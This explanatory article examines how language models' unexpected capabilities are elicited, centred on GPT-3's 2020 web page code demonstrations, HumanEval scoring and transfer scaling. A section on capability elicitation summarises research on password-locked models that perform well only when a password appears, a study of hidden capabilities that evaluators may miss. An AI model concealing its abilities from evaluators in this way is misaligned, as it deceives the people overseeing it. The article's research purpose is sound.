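# Unexpected capabilities of language models revealed by little or no fine-tuning, and the case of web page code

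## What counts as an unexpected capability

In July 2020 the web developer Sharif Shameem gave GPT-3, a text-generating model from OpenAI, short English descriptions of web page elements, such as "a button that looks like a watermelon", and it returned code for them. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 specifically to program, and Shameem reported that he had written only two samples to show the model what he wanted.

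An unexpected capability, in the loosest sense, is anything a model can do that its developers or users did not foresee. The model may have had the ability all along, or it may have acquired it from the training meant to reveal it. Bringing the ability out may have taken anywhere from two examples to two million. People may also have been surprised only because they had not looked for it. Distinguishing these cases requires terms that commentators in 2020 often used carelessly.

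### Training a model and prompting it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets these numbers by running the network over a vast collection of text. Suppose that the collection includes a web design tutorial in which the phrase "a blue button that says Subscribe" stands above this line of code:

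`<button style="background: blue">Subscribe</button>`

The network predicts a line of web page code token by token, and training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Training does not label the code as web design, and it follows the same procedure for recipes, court reports and football results.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to follow requests. If a user enters only "a blue button that says Subscribe", the model may well continue with "in the top right corner of the page", because descriptions of web pages often read that way. The user then gets no code and learns very little about whether the model could have written it.

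One remedy is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. A developer collects descriptions of buttons, pairs each with its code and continues training on the pairs. This changes the model's weights so that it answers a bare description with code. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the usual size of such a dataset as thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, but it can be much larger. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, a model specialised in programming, which was made by fine-tuning GPT models on 100 billion tokens from 159 gigabytes of Python files. Training on that scale can add a great deal that the original model lacked.

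The other remedy, few-shot prompting, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user writes a few worked examples into the model's input, such as a description of a red button followed by its code and a description of a text box followed by its code. The input then ends with a new description, "a blue button that says Subscribe", so the most likely continuation is code. Brown and colleagues typically supplied between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. They called a prompt with a single example "one-shot" and one with only an instruction "zero-shot".

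Shameem's demonstrations belong under few-shot prompting, because he changed only the input to GPT-3. AIhub, a website about AI research, collected Twitter posts about the model from that summer, including Shameem's remark about his two samples. In another post, dated 18 July, Shreya Shankar wrote that users "cannot fine-tune the models" and that the interface had basically one function, taking in some text and predicting the next several tokens. *MIT Technology Review*, in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, described Shameem as "tweaking GPT-3" so that it produced HTML, the markup language of web pages. A reader could easily take that to mean he had changed the model.

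Post-training is all training after pretraining. It includes instruction tuning, in which a model trains on requests paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training reinforces those that score highly. A post-trained model treats "make me a blue Subscribe button" as a request without needing examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in general-purpose AI come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, although larger pretraining runs continue to help. The report also counts extra computing power used while a model generates its answer as post-training, though this changes no weights. A surprising result from a current chat system is harder to trace to pretraining than one from GPT-3 in 2020, because much more has been done to the model since pretraining.

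### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

If a base model continues the button description with more description, that does not show whether it can write the code. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer working definitions for this situation, which they call informal, and say they know of no rigorous ones.

A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. For the button task, this means writing good code for many kinds of element, not just for a single example such as the watermelon. Whether a model exhibits a capability often depends heavily on the wording and layout of the prompt.

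A model *possesses* a capability if it exhibits that capability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively supply the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single words from French into English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not, since the model then only has to look the words up.

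A capability is *hidden* from a party, such as a developer or an auditor, if some prompt brings it out but that party does not know any such prompt. Nobody needs to have hidden it on purpose. A capability can be hidden from a company's safety team even when a user already knows a prompt that brings it out.

Shameem's prompt looks reasonable by the dictionary test. Two samples can show that the model should turn descriptions into code, and which notation it should use. They cannot supply the code for a drop-down menu if neither sample contains one, so whatever the model writes correctly beyond the samples has to come from its weights, which were set in pretraining. Brown and colleagues chose the term "few-shot" to stay neutral on whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from training. Recognition seems much more likely here, because there are only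 two samples and button code is so common on the web, but the samples do not prove it.

What counts as "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, and it gets harder to decide as prompts get longer. A manual for an unfamiliar programming library, pasted in ahead of the request, supplies facts that the model lacked but still leaves it to work out how to combine them. Greenblatt and colleagues note that the definition deliberately covers only what a person could exploit through prompts alone, and omits capabilities that easy fine-tuning would bring out. A model that fails at buttons under every prompt but succeeds after training on ten pairs does not, strictly, possess the capability. Many researchers would still call the capability latent, meaning that the model has it but does not show it under the prompts tried so far. They use *elicitation* for any method of making a model show what it can do,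 whether by prompting, fine-tuning, tools or repeated sampling.

### Why absence is hard to prove

One reasonable prompt that works on representative inputs is enough to show that a model has a capability. Showing that the model lacks it would mean ruling out every reasonable prompt, and nobody can try them all: a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^60 different strings of twenty words. An evaluator therefore reports the best score among the prompts tried, and the best score among all reasonable prompts is at least that high. For this reason, Greenblatt and colleagues treat the results of current prompting techniques as a lower bound on what could be elicited.

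A test can greatly underestimate a model's capability for trivial reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who happened to write that way would have underrated those models. Chen and colleagues found early on that GPT-3 could generate simple Python programs from short descriptions, yet in the same paper it solved 0% of the problems in their formal test. Both findings can be correct, because the 0% result applies to a particular set of problems and a particular way of asking.

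Fine-tuning is a stronger probe because it does not depend on anyone guessing the right words, but its successes are ambiguous. If a model writes buttons after training on 5,000 pairs, the training may have brought out an existing ability or created a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that in earlier studies where brief fine-tuning undid a model's safety training, it was not always clear whether the fine-tuning had elicited hidden capabilities or re-introduced them. They avoid the problem in their own experiments by using models that they trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Failure is also inconclusive. The demonstrations may be poor, or the model may not generalise from them, and reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a good answer that the model never produces.

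Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) state in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the usual measures do not cleanly separate eliciting a capability from teaching it. A latent capability and an absent one can start from identical scores when a model gets no examples, and both can improve with more training data. They add that the difference matters in practice because someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent capability, whereas having to teach an absent one is a higher and more predictable barrier. If testers have not seen a harmful capability, the assurance this gives therefore depends on how thoroughly they searched for it.

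### Three sources of surprise

A model's capability can be unexpected for different reasons, and each calls for different evidence. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two such reasons.

**An abrupt rise with scale.** As developers increase a model's size, data and computing power together, its average error in predicting text falls along a smooth, predictable curve, but its performance on a particular task can jump. The best-known example from Ganguli and colleagues is three-digit addition, which the smaller GPT-3 models almost never got right and the largest usually did. They compare this with the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average error barely changes. Researchers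 call the pattern emergence when performance stays near chance over a range of model sizes and then climbs. Detecting it requires testing models of different sizes on the same task.

A language model accepts text on any subject, and its developers can test only a small part of that range. Ganguli and colleagues conclude that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to enter an input that calls on them. They tried this out on a use they consider improper, predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Given descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63% accuracy, while COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, reached 66%. Neither figure is good, and the model also reproduced much of COMPAS's racial bias. Still, nobody had set out to build a recidivism predictor, and anyone could use the model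 as one by typing in the question. By contrast, GPT-3's developers chose to test addition, so they saw the score jump.

**Less adaptation than expected.** People may suspect that a model could learn a task but overestimate the effort by a factor of a thousand. In 2020, researchers expected strong performance on a new task to require fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, and Brown and colleagues wrote that few-shot results had so far been much worse than those of the best fine-tuned models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gathers later evidence against that expectation. Researchers have adapted models by fine-tuning on few examples, by changing only a small fraction of the weights, or by writing a careful prompt and changing no weights. All three lines of work support the superficial alignment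 hypothesis, the claim that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mainly brings them out. Critics of the hypothesis point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, but this is compatible with a model reaching a respectable level with little adaptation.

The web page case is a clear and extreme instance of little adaptation, since it took only two examples and no change to the weights. It also fits the description of a question nobody had asked, though some people at OpenAI may have been asking it. The headline results in the GPT-3 paper concern translation, question answering, arithmetic and similar tasks, and the programmer John Carmack called the discovery that GPT-3 could more or less write code "almost accidental". But Chen and colleagues report that they collected the training data for Codex in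 May 2020, two months before Shameem's posts, so some people at OpenAI were evidently already considering programming. The capability surprised the public and the first outside users, but it may have surprised OpenAI much less.

The case does not show an abrupt rise with scale, although people often cite it as if it did. The outputs all came from GPT-3, so we cannot tell from them whether a model a tenth of its size would have failed completely or done the same job slightly worse. The posts also do not quite meet the definition of possession, because a developer who shares striking successes has not sampled representative inputs. Shameem mentioned a few exceptions, such as tables whose code ran past the output limit.

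A published demonstration can prove that a model produced a given result at least once and, if it includes the full prompt, how little help the model had. Unit tests and benchmarks measure how often the model succeeds on the prompts tested. Comparisons across model sizes can show whether an ability rose abruptly. Small training experiments measure how much adaptation was enough, and experiments with planted capabilities check whether an elicitation method finds them. Theory can explain why a little adaptation might be enough. Only a forecast written before the test can show that somebody expected the capability.

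## Case reports: the GPT-3 web page demonstrations of 2020

### The posts of July 2020

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 at the end of May 2020, but for some weeks hardly anyone outside the company could use the model. On 11 June Fortune (2020) reported on a new OpenAI product for building apps that understand human language. The product was an API, through which a developer's program sends text to a model on OpenAI's servers and gets the continuation back. OpenAI ran it as a private beta. According to Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a newsletter round-up from that summer, a few companies and researchers had access first, and OpenAI later invited people from a waiting list. MIT Technology Review reported that the company wanted these outside developers to help it explore what GPT-3 could do.

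The public took little notice until mid-July. Max Woolf (minimaxir, 2020), a data scientist with beta access, traces the sudden excitement to one viral post by Sharif Shameem. The post showed a layout generator, a web page where Shameem typed a description into a text box. GPT-3 returned JSX, a notation for writing HTML-like page elements inside JavaScript, and the page displayed the result.

One of Shameem's descriptions asked for "large text in red that says WELCOME TO MY NEWSLETTER", followed by a blue Subscribe button. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had been testing GPT-3 since June, recorded another, which asked for "5 buttons, each with a random color and number between 1–10". A few days after the first post, Shameem recreated Google's home page. Business Insider later interviewed him and reported that he had typed "the google logo, a search box, and 2 lightgrey buttons" and the words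 for each button.

On 17 July Shameem announced a "functioning" app in React, a JavaScript library for building interactive pages. This was more demanding than a layout, which only has to look right. Web developers shared the post, and one of them opened a forum discussion, *If any of you are on Twitter and following the tech trends*, by calling it both amazing and frightening. Gwern lists two small React programs among Shameem's demonstrations, a balance that can be raised and lowered and a very simple to-do list. The balance program has to store a number, change it when the user clicks and redraw the page with the new value. Gwern judged that Shameem's code would often work or need relatively minor fixes.

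### How a prompt with two examples produces a page

Many of the demonstrations on social media left out the prompt, as Woolf complained, but the way the API worked and Shameem's remark about two samples are enough to reconstruct the prompt's general form. The prompt below is an illustration, not Shameem's own text.

```
description: a green button that says Go
code: <button style={{backgroundColor: 'green'}}>Go</button>

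description: a box where I can type my name
code: <input type="text" placeholder="Your name" />

description: a big red newsletter heading, then a blue Subscribe button
code:
```

The two finished pairs stay the same for every request. When somebody types a description into the text box, the developer's program puts it in third place and sends the whole text to GPT-3. The text breaks off after "code:". In both earlier pairs, JSX that matches the description follows that word, so the most probable continuation is JSX that matches the third description. GPT-3 produces it token by token, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A good continuation would be:

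```
<div>
  <h1 style={{color: 'red'}}>My newsletter</h1>
  <button style={{backgroundColor: 'blue'}}>Subscribe</button>
</div>
```

Neither example contains a heading or a `div` element that groups two other elements. The prompt does show how to write a colour in JSX, where the syntax differs slightly from ordinary HTML, so the model can copy that part.

The developer also chooses a setting called temperature. At zero, the system always picks the most probable next token, while higher values allow less probable ones. Woolf recommends high temperatures for fun, creative text and 0.0 for functional uses such as web page mock-ups, where an unusual choice of bracket is a mistake.

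After the last closing tag, GPT-3 will continue the prompt's pattern with a blank line and a fourth description unless the developer's program cuts the output off. The program then passes the JSX to ordinary software, which translates it into JavaScript, and the browser draws a heading and a button. GPT-3 never receives the picture, so it cannot correct a heading that is too large or a button that is in the wrong place. If it omits a closing bracket, the translation fails and the user sees an error instead of a page.

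### Jordan Singer's plugin

On 18 July, Jordan Singer, a product designer at the payments company Square, posted a plugin for Figma, a program for designing app screens. He described a photo-sharing app in ordinary English, and the plugin drew a screen for it. The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) reported that Singer had shown GPT-3 several descriptions with the matching Figma code, after which it could write such code by itself.

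Singer's own account is different. In the thread announcing the plugin, posted as jsngr (2020), he explained that GPT-3 generated a "basic representation" of the design, which he then translated into Figma plugin code. According to his newsletter of the following day, *I build my ideas #8* (2020), the representation was in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled lists. For the photo app, a list called "navigation" contained a camera icon, the title "Photos" and a message icon, and a list called "photos" contained a user icon, a photo, a heart and a chat bubble.

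Singer's hand-written code did everything else. It drew the outline of a phone and arranged the items inside it. It fetched a sample picture from Unsplash, a library of free photographs, wherever the list had `{"frame": "photo"}`, and took the icons from another public collection. Singer admitted in the thread that more was happening "in the plugin logic" than he would have liked. He also warned in the newsletter that the order of the items mattered and that there was little room for error. His printed example lacks one quotation mark, which is enough for a standard JSON parser to reject it.

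Singer had already built much of this machinery in 2018 for a tool called Assistant, which turned commands such as "draw a red circle 500px" into JSON and then into drawings. Assistant handled one instruction at a time, but with GPT-3 a single loose description could produce a whole screen of components.

The plugin is therefore weaker evidence than Shameem's generator that GPT-3 could write interface code, because the model's output was closer to a list of parts than to a program. But it is better evidence of how quickly GPT-3 could adapt to a new format. JSX was common on the web before GPT-3 was trained, so Shameem's two samples may only have indicated which familiar notation he wanted. Singer described screens in his own format, and Gwern wrote that he had apparently invented a new layout language and taught it to GPT-3 through examples. Much of the format was still familiar, since JSON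 is common and "navigation" and "icon" are obvious labels for the parts of an app, but the particular arrangement had to come from the prompt. Singer reports that after only two examples GPT-3 was producing JSON in the expected form, along with new app descriptions, which one would expect from a model that continues a pattern without a stopping rule.

### What people meant by "training"

Most people who described these demonstrations in 2020 used words suggesting that the model had been changed. Fanatical Futurist (2020) wrote that Shameem "modified" GPT-3 to produce HTML. The web design company Themesberg, in *We built an OpenAI powered Tailwind CSS code generator using GPT-3*, said it had to "train the AI" before getting good results. Singer wrote that he trained GPT-3 on a few examples. In the same newsletter, he used the same verb for Assistant, where he had actually trained a separate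 language service to recognise commands.

GPT-3's weights did not change in any of the July demonstrations. Gwern noted that OpenAI did not yet support any training through its API. Woolf said people commonly misunderstood the demonstrations as coming from a model trained on a new dataset. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, had only hinted that a fine-tuning feature might arrive later in July.

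Only Business Insider's article seems to contradict this. It describes Shameem as training GPT-3 with datasets from websites that hold code samples, such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. He may have copied samples from those sites into his prompts, or the reporter may have confused his work with GPT-3's pretraining. Either explanation would fit what the beta allowed in July, which did not include fine-tuning.

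The newsletter Dynamically Typed described trying both methods on one task, inventing podcast episode titles and summaries. Its writer had fine-tuned GPT-2, the previous model, on the details of all earlier episodes, with 600 to 1,000 passes through them, which took about half an hour on a graphics processor. With GPT-3 he pasted about 30 episodes into the input box, typed "Title:" and got new ones. The fine-tuned GPT-2 kept what it had learned in its weights, whereas GPT-3 needed the 30 episodes again for every request and without them was the same model that every other customer had. Woolf concluded from this that a start-up whose product was a clever prompt had little protection, because a rival could work out the prompt and use the identical model.

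The loose language is somewhat excusable. Gwern points out that although the weights stay fixed, the numbers the network computes change as it processes a prompt, and for the length of that prompt they make it behave like a model built for the task. Someone who saw only the outputs would have had trouble telling this from training. But the distinction determines what the demonstrations are evidence for, because training on thousands of web pages could itself have supplied the ability.

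### Who was surprised, and when

John Carmack was describing the discovery from the outside when he called it "almost accidental." In the same tweet, which Fanatical Futurist quotes at greater length, he said that AI research had seemed to have an "odd blind spot" about automating programming. He had suspected a subconscious self-preservation instinct, since the researchers were programmers themselves.

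About two months earlier, in May 2020, OpenAI had publicly shown a model that wrote code from English instructions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented it at Build, Microsoft's developer conference. VentureBeat (2020) found the demonstration incredible but "not terribly practical". On 22 May, the blogger dmm (2020) noted in *OpenAI code generation breakthrough* that the system had been trained on a large subset of GitHub, the main public repository of software. WIRED later described it as a language model that was fine-tuned with code from GitHub and generated lines of Python. The word "fine-tuned" is accurate here. The Build model had been trained on a great deal of code, which makes this a different achievement from Shameem's.

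OpenAI also knew that GPT-3 without such training could write simple Python programs from docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers put inside their functions. Chen and colleagues called this ability rudimentary but exciting. They do not say when it was discovered, but it was probably before Shameem's posts, because they give the discovery as a reason for building Codex, and they collected Codex's training data in May 2020.

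The public also had clues. Gwern's list of examples from the API's original home page includes "Natural Language Shell" and "Code Completion". The shell example turned English requests into terminal commands, a task much like turning English into JSX. Gwern suspected that the code completion example used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on GitHub, since ordinary GPT-3 was not very good at Python.

The New York Times nevertheless wrote in November 2020 that GPT-3's ability to write code "surprised even the designers", without attributing this to anyone by name. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the paper that GPT-3 had a capability "no one thought possible", but he was talking about learning a task from a few examples, not about code. The designers were most likely surprised earlier, in the spring. Datamation's report on Build had already listed code generation among the model's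 "initially unexpected" abilities.

None of these accounts mentions anyone at OpenAI producing a web page from two samples before July. In *Language & Coding Creativity* (2022), Mira Murati of OpenAI credited developers with demonstrating such mock-ups. By the time Shameem posted, therefore, OpenAI knew that GPT-3 could write some simple code and had good reason to expect more, but how easily it produced working pages may still have been news to the company. The discovery was not entirely accidental, since OpenAI had given outsiders access partly so that they would find things like this.

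### How far the demonstrations can be trusted

Woolf's main complaint was that people posted their best results. When he had GPT-3 write jokes in the style of his own tweets, he judged 30–40% of them usable, compared with 5–10% from GPT-2. He thought this was a massive improvement but still far too unreliable for a commercial product. He argued that a developer might do better to write a React component by hand if it took several seconds to generate and three attempts to get right.

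A single posted success is weak evidence of a model's reliability. Suppose that each attempt works independently with probability *p*, and that a developer makes *n* attempts and posts a success if there is one. The chance of having something to post is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 20 attempts, a model that works half the time will almost certainly succeed at least once, but a model that works only one time in twenty still has a 64% chance of doing so. A reader who sees only the success can barely tell the two models apart. Shameem also had a reason to choose his examples carefully, because he was founding a company, Debuild, around the generator and collecting sign-ups for it.

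Selection alone cannot explain these successes, though. Picking the best of 20 attempts can make an occasional success look reliable, but the model still has to produce working code some of the time, and a program that chose tokens at random would almost never write a working Subscribe button. Other developers soon had similar results. Dynamically Typed lists two more who generated React components with GPT-3, and Themesberg built a generator for Tailwind, a popular system for styling web pages. Its first published example was perfect, and the second had what the company called "extra garbage results". The New York Times reported that Singer's code was sometimes flawed but typically worked after "a tweak or two", and Singer told the paper that it was not perfect but "very, very close". These are impressions rather than measurements, but they consistently suggest that GPT-3 succeeded often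 enough to be useful to someone who could fix its mistakes.

The missing prompts are a more serious problem for judging how much help the model had. The web developer adamj wrote in *Fun with GPT-3* (18 July) that Shameem's generator needed only a plain English description as a prompt. The user typed just a description, but GPT-3 also received the samples. If one of them had contained a Google-style search page, recreating Google's home page would have been little more than copying. Shameem said he wrote only two samples, and nothing suggests otherwise, but viewers could not check.

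Some requests were stricter tests than others. Nobody has a fixed idea of what "a button that looks like a watermelon" should look like, so almost any round green-and-red object would pass. The request for five buttons with random colours and numbers is less obviously ambiguous. The code could pick new values every time the page loads or contain fixed ones, and a screenshot would look the same either way. Google's home page is a stricter test because its appearance is well known. The React balance is stricter still, because the program is broken if the number stays the same after a click.

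Poorly written code can also produce a correct picture. Five nearly identical lines can draw the same five buttons as a short loop, but the loop is much easier to extend to fifty buttons. For the nontechnical users Shameem hoped to serve, this would matter only when they needed to change something.

The demonstrations were also all short. Shameem had reported that the code for tables could run past the output limit, and Murati acknowledged that GPT-3 tended to repeat itself and lose coherence over long passages. Singer's design partly avoided this problem because the model wrote only a compact list, which ordinary code then expanded. Still, a working one-screen to-do list is poor evidence that GPT-3 could have written a large website. Altman said that month that the hype was "way too much" and that the model sometimes made "very silly mistakes".

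Failures had to be interpreted as cautiously as successes. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti had reported that GPT-3 could solve x + 4 = 10 but answered 50000 to x + 40000 = 100000, which they took to be one of its limits. GPT-3 gave the right answer when Gwern wrote the larger numbers with commas, as 40,000 and 100,000, lowered the temperature and had the API choose the most probable of 20 completions. Gwern concluded, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." By that standard, Shameem's handful of working pages established that GPT-3 could write interface code. Estimating how often it could do so would have required choosing a list of requests in advance and reporting every result, which none of the developers did.

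### From a sketch to a website

Outsiders had stumbled on the 2020 demonstrations, but in March 2023 OpenAI prepared a similar one itself for the livestream that introduced GPT-4. Greg Brockman photographed a rough notebook sketch of a joke website, and the model turned the photograph into working HTML and JavaScript. He needed no sample pairs, because GPT-4 accepted images as input and OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions. Later that year, Matuschak (2023) observed in *AI-generated UIs* that GPT-4 could build simple graphical applications from written specifications and then revise them. He called this primitive, "but it's the beginning of something".

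## Unit tests: what GPT-3 and Codex could program in 2021

In July 2021, OpenAI published the kind of test that Shameem's web page demonstrations had lacked a year earlier. Chen and colleagues chose programming problems in advance, had each model attempt all of them, and ran the code to see whether it worked. The results therefore include failures as well as successes, but they are only indirect evidence about Shameem's web pages because the problems call for short Python functions.

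### HumanEval

The test, called HumanEval, has 164 problems. Each one gives the model the first line of a function, which states its name and inputs, and a docstring describing what it should do, often with an example or two. The model writes the rest. Unit tests then call the function and compare its output with the right answer. Each problem has 7.7 unit tests on average, and a solution counts only if it passes all of them.

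Chen and colleagues used hand-written problems because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to existing exercises are common. More than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces. The researchers also rejected the older method of comparing generated code with a reference solution, since two programs can do the same job while sharing little text. When they tried BLEU, a measure of textual overlap, incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

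One problem asks for a function that reports whether a number is prime. Chen and colleagues print eight random attempts by the programming model Codex, and three are correct. One of the other five contains only a placeholder. The remaining four share a mistake, which in its simplest form looks like this:

```
def is_prime(n):
    for d in range(2, n):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
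    return True
```

When `n` is 1, the loop has no divisors to try, so the function returns `True`, although 1 is not prime. The docstring lists this case among its examples. A single unit test is enough to catch the error, which a reader could easily miss at a glance.

### Computing pass@k

Since models sample their answers, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. HumanEval therefore measures pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* samples passes all the tests. If each sample passes independently with probability *p*, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The same formula gives a developer's chance of having at least one success to post after *k* attempts.

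Nobody knows *p*, so the tester has to estimate it. Generating exactly *k* samples and noting whether any of them passes yields only a yes or a no, which can easily change from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generated *n* = 200 samples for each problem and counted the number *c* that passed. They then calculated how often a group of *k* samples, picked from the *n* without repetition, would include a success. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, there are C(*n*, *k*) possible groups, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them consist entirely of failures. The estimate for one problem is therefore:

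pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The model's score is the average of this estimate over all the problems. For the eight attempts at the prime number function, *n* is 8 and *c* is 3. With *k* = 2, there are 28 possible pairs, of which 10 contain two failures, so the estimate is 1 − 10/28, or about 64%. With *k* = 1, the estimate is the share of correct samples, 37.5%.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the true value. The probability that all *k* samples in a given group fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The share of groups in which every sample fails is an average over all groups, so its expected value is also (1 − *p*)^*k*.

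Putting the observed success rate, *c*/*n*, into the original formula in place of *p* gives an estimate that is too low on average. Suppose that *p* is one half and the tester takes two samples. The true pass@2 is 75%. The estimate is 0% if neither sample passes, 75% if one does and 100% if both do. These outcomes have probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so the average estimate is 62.5%.

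### The scores, and which GPT-3 earned them

With one sample per problem, a GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of the 164 problems. Chen and colleagues compared it with Codex and with GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two openly released models whose pretraining text was about 8% GitHub code.

| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
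| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

The paper's summary gives GPT-J's pass@1 as 11.4%. Codex-S is Codex trained further on problems much like those in the test.

The pass@100 column is relevant only if someone can recognise the right answer among a hundred samples, which in practice requires already having the unit tests. Without them, a user can pick the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token. Codex-S solved 44.5% of the problems this way, so only users who can check the results get much of the gain from repeated sampling.

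The summary's 0% for "GPT-3" comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters, but the 2020 demonstrations used the version with 175 billion. The test prompt also described the function without including any solved problems, whereas Shameem's prompt contained two finished samples.

The closest thing to a formal test of the larger model had come out two months earlier. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from programming practice and competition sites. They used half of these to test the largest GPT-3 then available, which they describe as "speculated" to have 175 billion parameters. With worked examples in its prompt, it solved 0.2% of the introductory problems, or two out of 1,000. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 1.3% after training on 30 GB of Python and fine-tuning on the other half of the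 problems.

These results are hard to dismiss, but APPS problems are very different from a request like "a button that looks like a watermelon". They average 293 words, and many require the solver to work out from a story which algorithm to use. The results don't show how GPT-3 would have done on short, literal requests.

Even on a fixed set of problems, a model's score depends on the prompt. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested OpenAI's o3-mini with 27 versions of the same instructions, which varied the required format, the role assigned to the model and the urgency of the request. With the same weights, its score ranged from 59.8% to 91.5%. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists two published HumanEval scores for GPT-3.5, 48.1% and 68.9%, though part of that gap may come from different versions of the model. GPT's near-zero score in 2021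 likewise applies to only one kind of prompt.

GPT-5 has since surpassed all these scores, reaching 95.7% on HumanEval without worked examples, according to *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025). The test is still used, partly in the form of HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems but about 764 tests for each.

### Why Codex is not a case of little fine-tuning

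Codex started as a general text model and probably learned to program during fine-tuning, rather than already having a latent ability that fine-tuning brought out, because the fine-tuning was so extensive. Chen and colleagues report that training it on 100 billion tokens of Python took about as much computing power as the original training of the 12-billion-parameter GPT-3.

OpenAI's researchers had expected starting from GPT to help, since a model that already understands English should be better at following docstrings. To their surprise, models that started from GPT converged faster but ended up no better than models trained from scratch. Training on the Python files alone was enough to produce the final score, so that score is not evidence that GPT could already program.

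The step from Codex to Codex-S looks more like elicitation. GitHub files contain much besides self-contained functions, such as settings and stored data, and Chen and colleagues suspected that this mismatch was lowering the score. They gathered about 10,000 problems from competition and interview-practice sites and some 40,000 functions from working software. Codex then made 100 attempts at each problem, and they discarded those it never solved as either ambiguous or too hard. Training on the rest, which was still far more than a handful of examples, used fewer than 10 billion tokens and raised pass@1 from 28.8% to 37.7%. Since Codex could already solve every remaining problem at least occasionally, the extra training probably improved its reliability more than it taught it new kinds of program.

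Since May 2025, OpenAI has also used the name Codex for a cloud-based software engineering agent, according to an update on the web page for the paper by Chen and colleagues.

### How much Python is pretraining worth?

That pretraining made no difference to Codex's final score does not mean that it contributes nothing to programming. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured its contribution in characters of Python. They trained models of many sizes on Python, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to predict Python equally well. They call this amount the effective data transferred, *D*_T, and found that a simple formula fits it when fine-tuning data is scarce:

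*D*_T = *k* × (*D*_F)^α × *N*^β

*D*_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, and *N* is the number of parameters. For the move from English to Python, *k* is about 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. In the main example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and pretraining was worth roughly 300 million more, or 1,000 times the fine-tuning data. The formula gives about 140 million, so its results are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

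Because α is so small, ten times as much fine-tuning data increases *D*_T by only about half. The larger the fine-tuning dataset, the less pretraining adds relative to it. If we put Codex's 12 billion parameters and 159 GB of Python files into the formula, pretraining adds the equivalent of about 8% more Python. The fit breaks down with that much data, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a contribution of this size could easily go unnoticed in the final score. Hernandez and colleagues found that, among their smallest models, pretraining made the result worse when Python was plentiful. They called this "ossification", suggesting that the pretrained weights adapted poorly to the new data.

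Shameem's prompt is closer to the opposite extreme, where the model sees few or no examples. Hernandez and colleagues estimate that for a model the size of GPT-3, pretraining on text is equivalent to training on about 370 million characters of Python. Adding 300 characters of examples, roughly the length of two or three short samples of button code, multiplies this by 2.8. The total is about a billion characters, still less than 1% of what Codex trained on. Given this estimate, it is not surprising that two samples helped so much, or that the result was still far short of Codex.

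Hernandez and colleagues call the calculation speculative, for good reason. It extends the formula to models a hundred times larger and datasets 100,000 times smaller than those they tested, and it treats examples in a prompt as if they were fine-tuning data. The formula also describes how well a model predicts Python text, not whether it can write programs that run.

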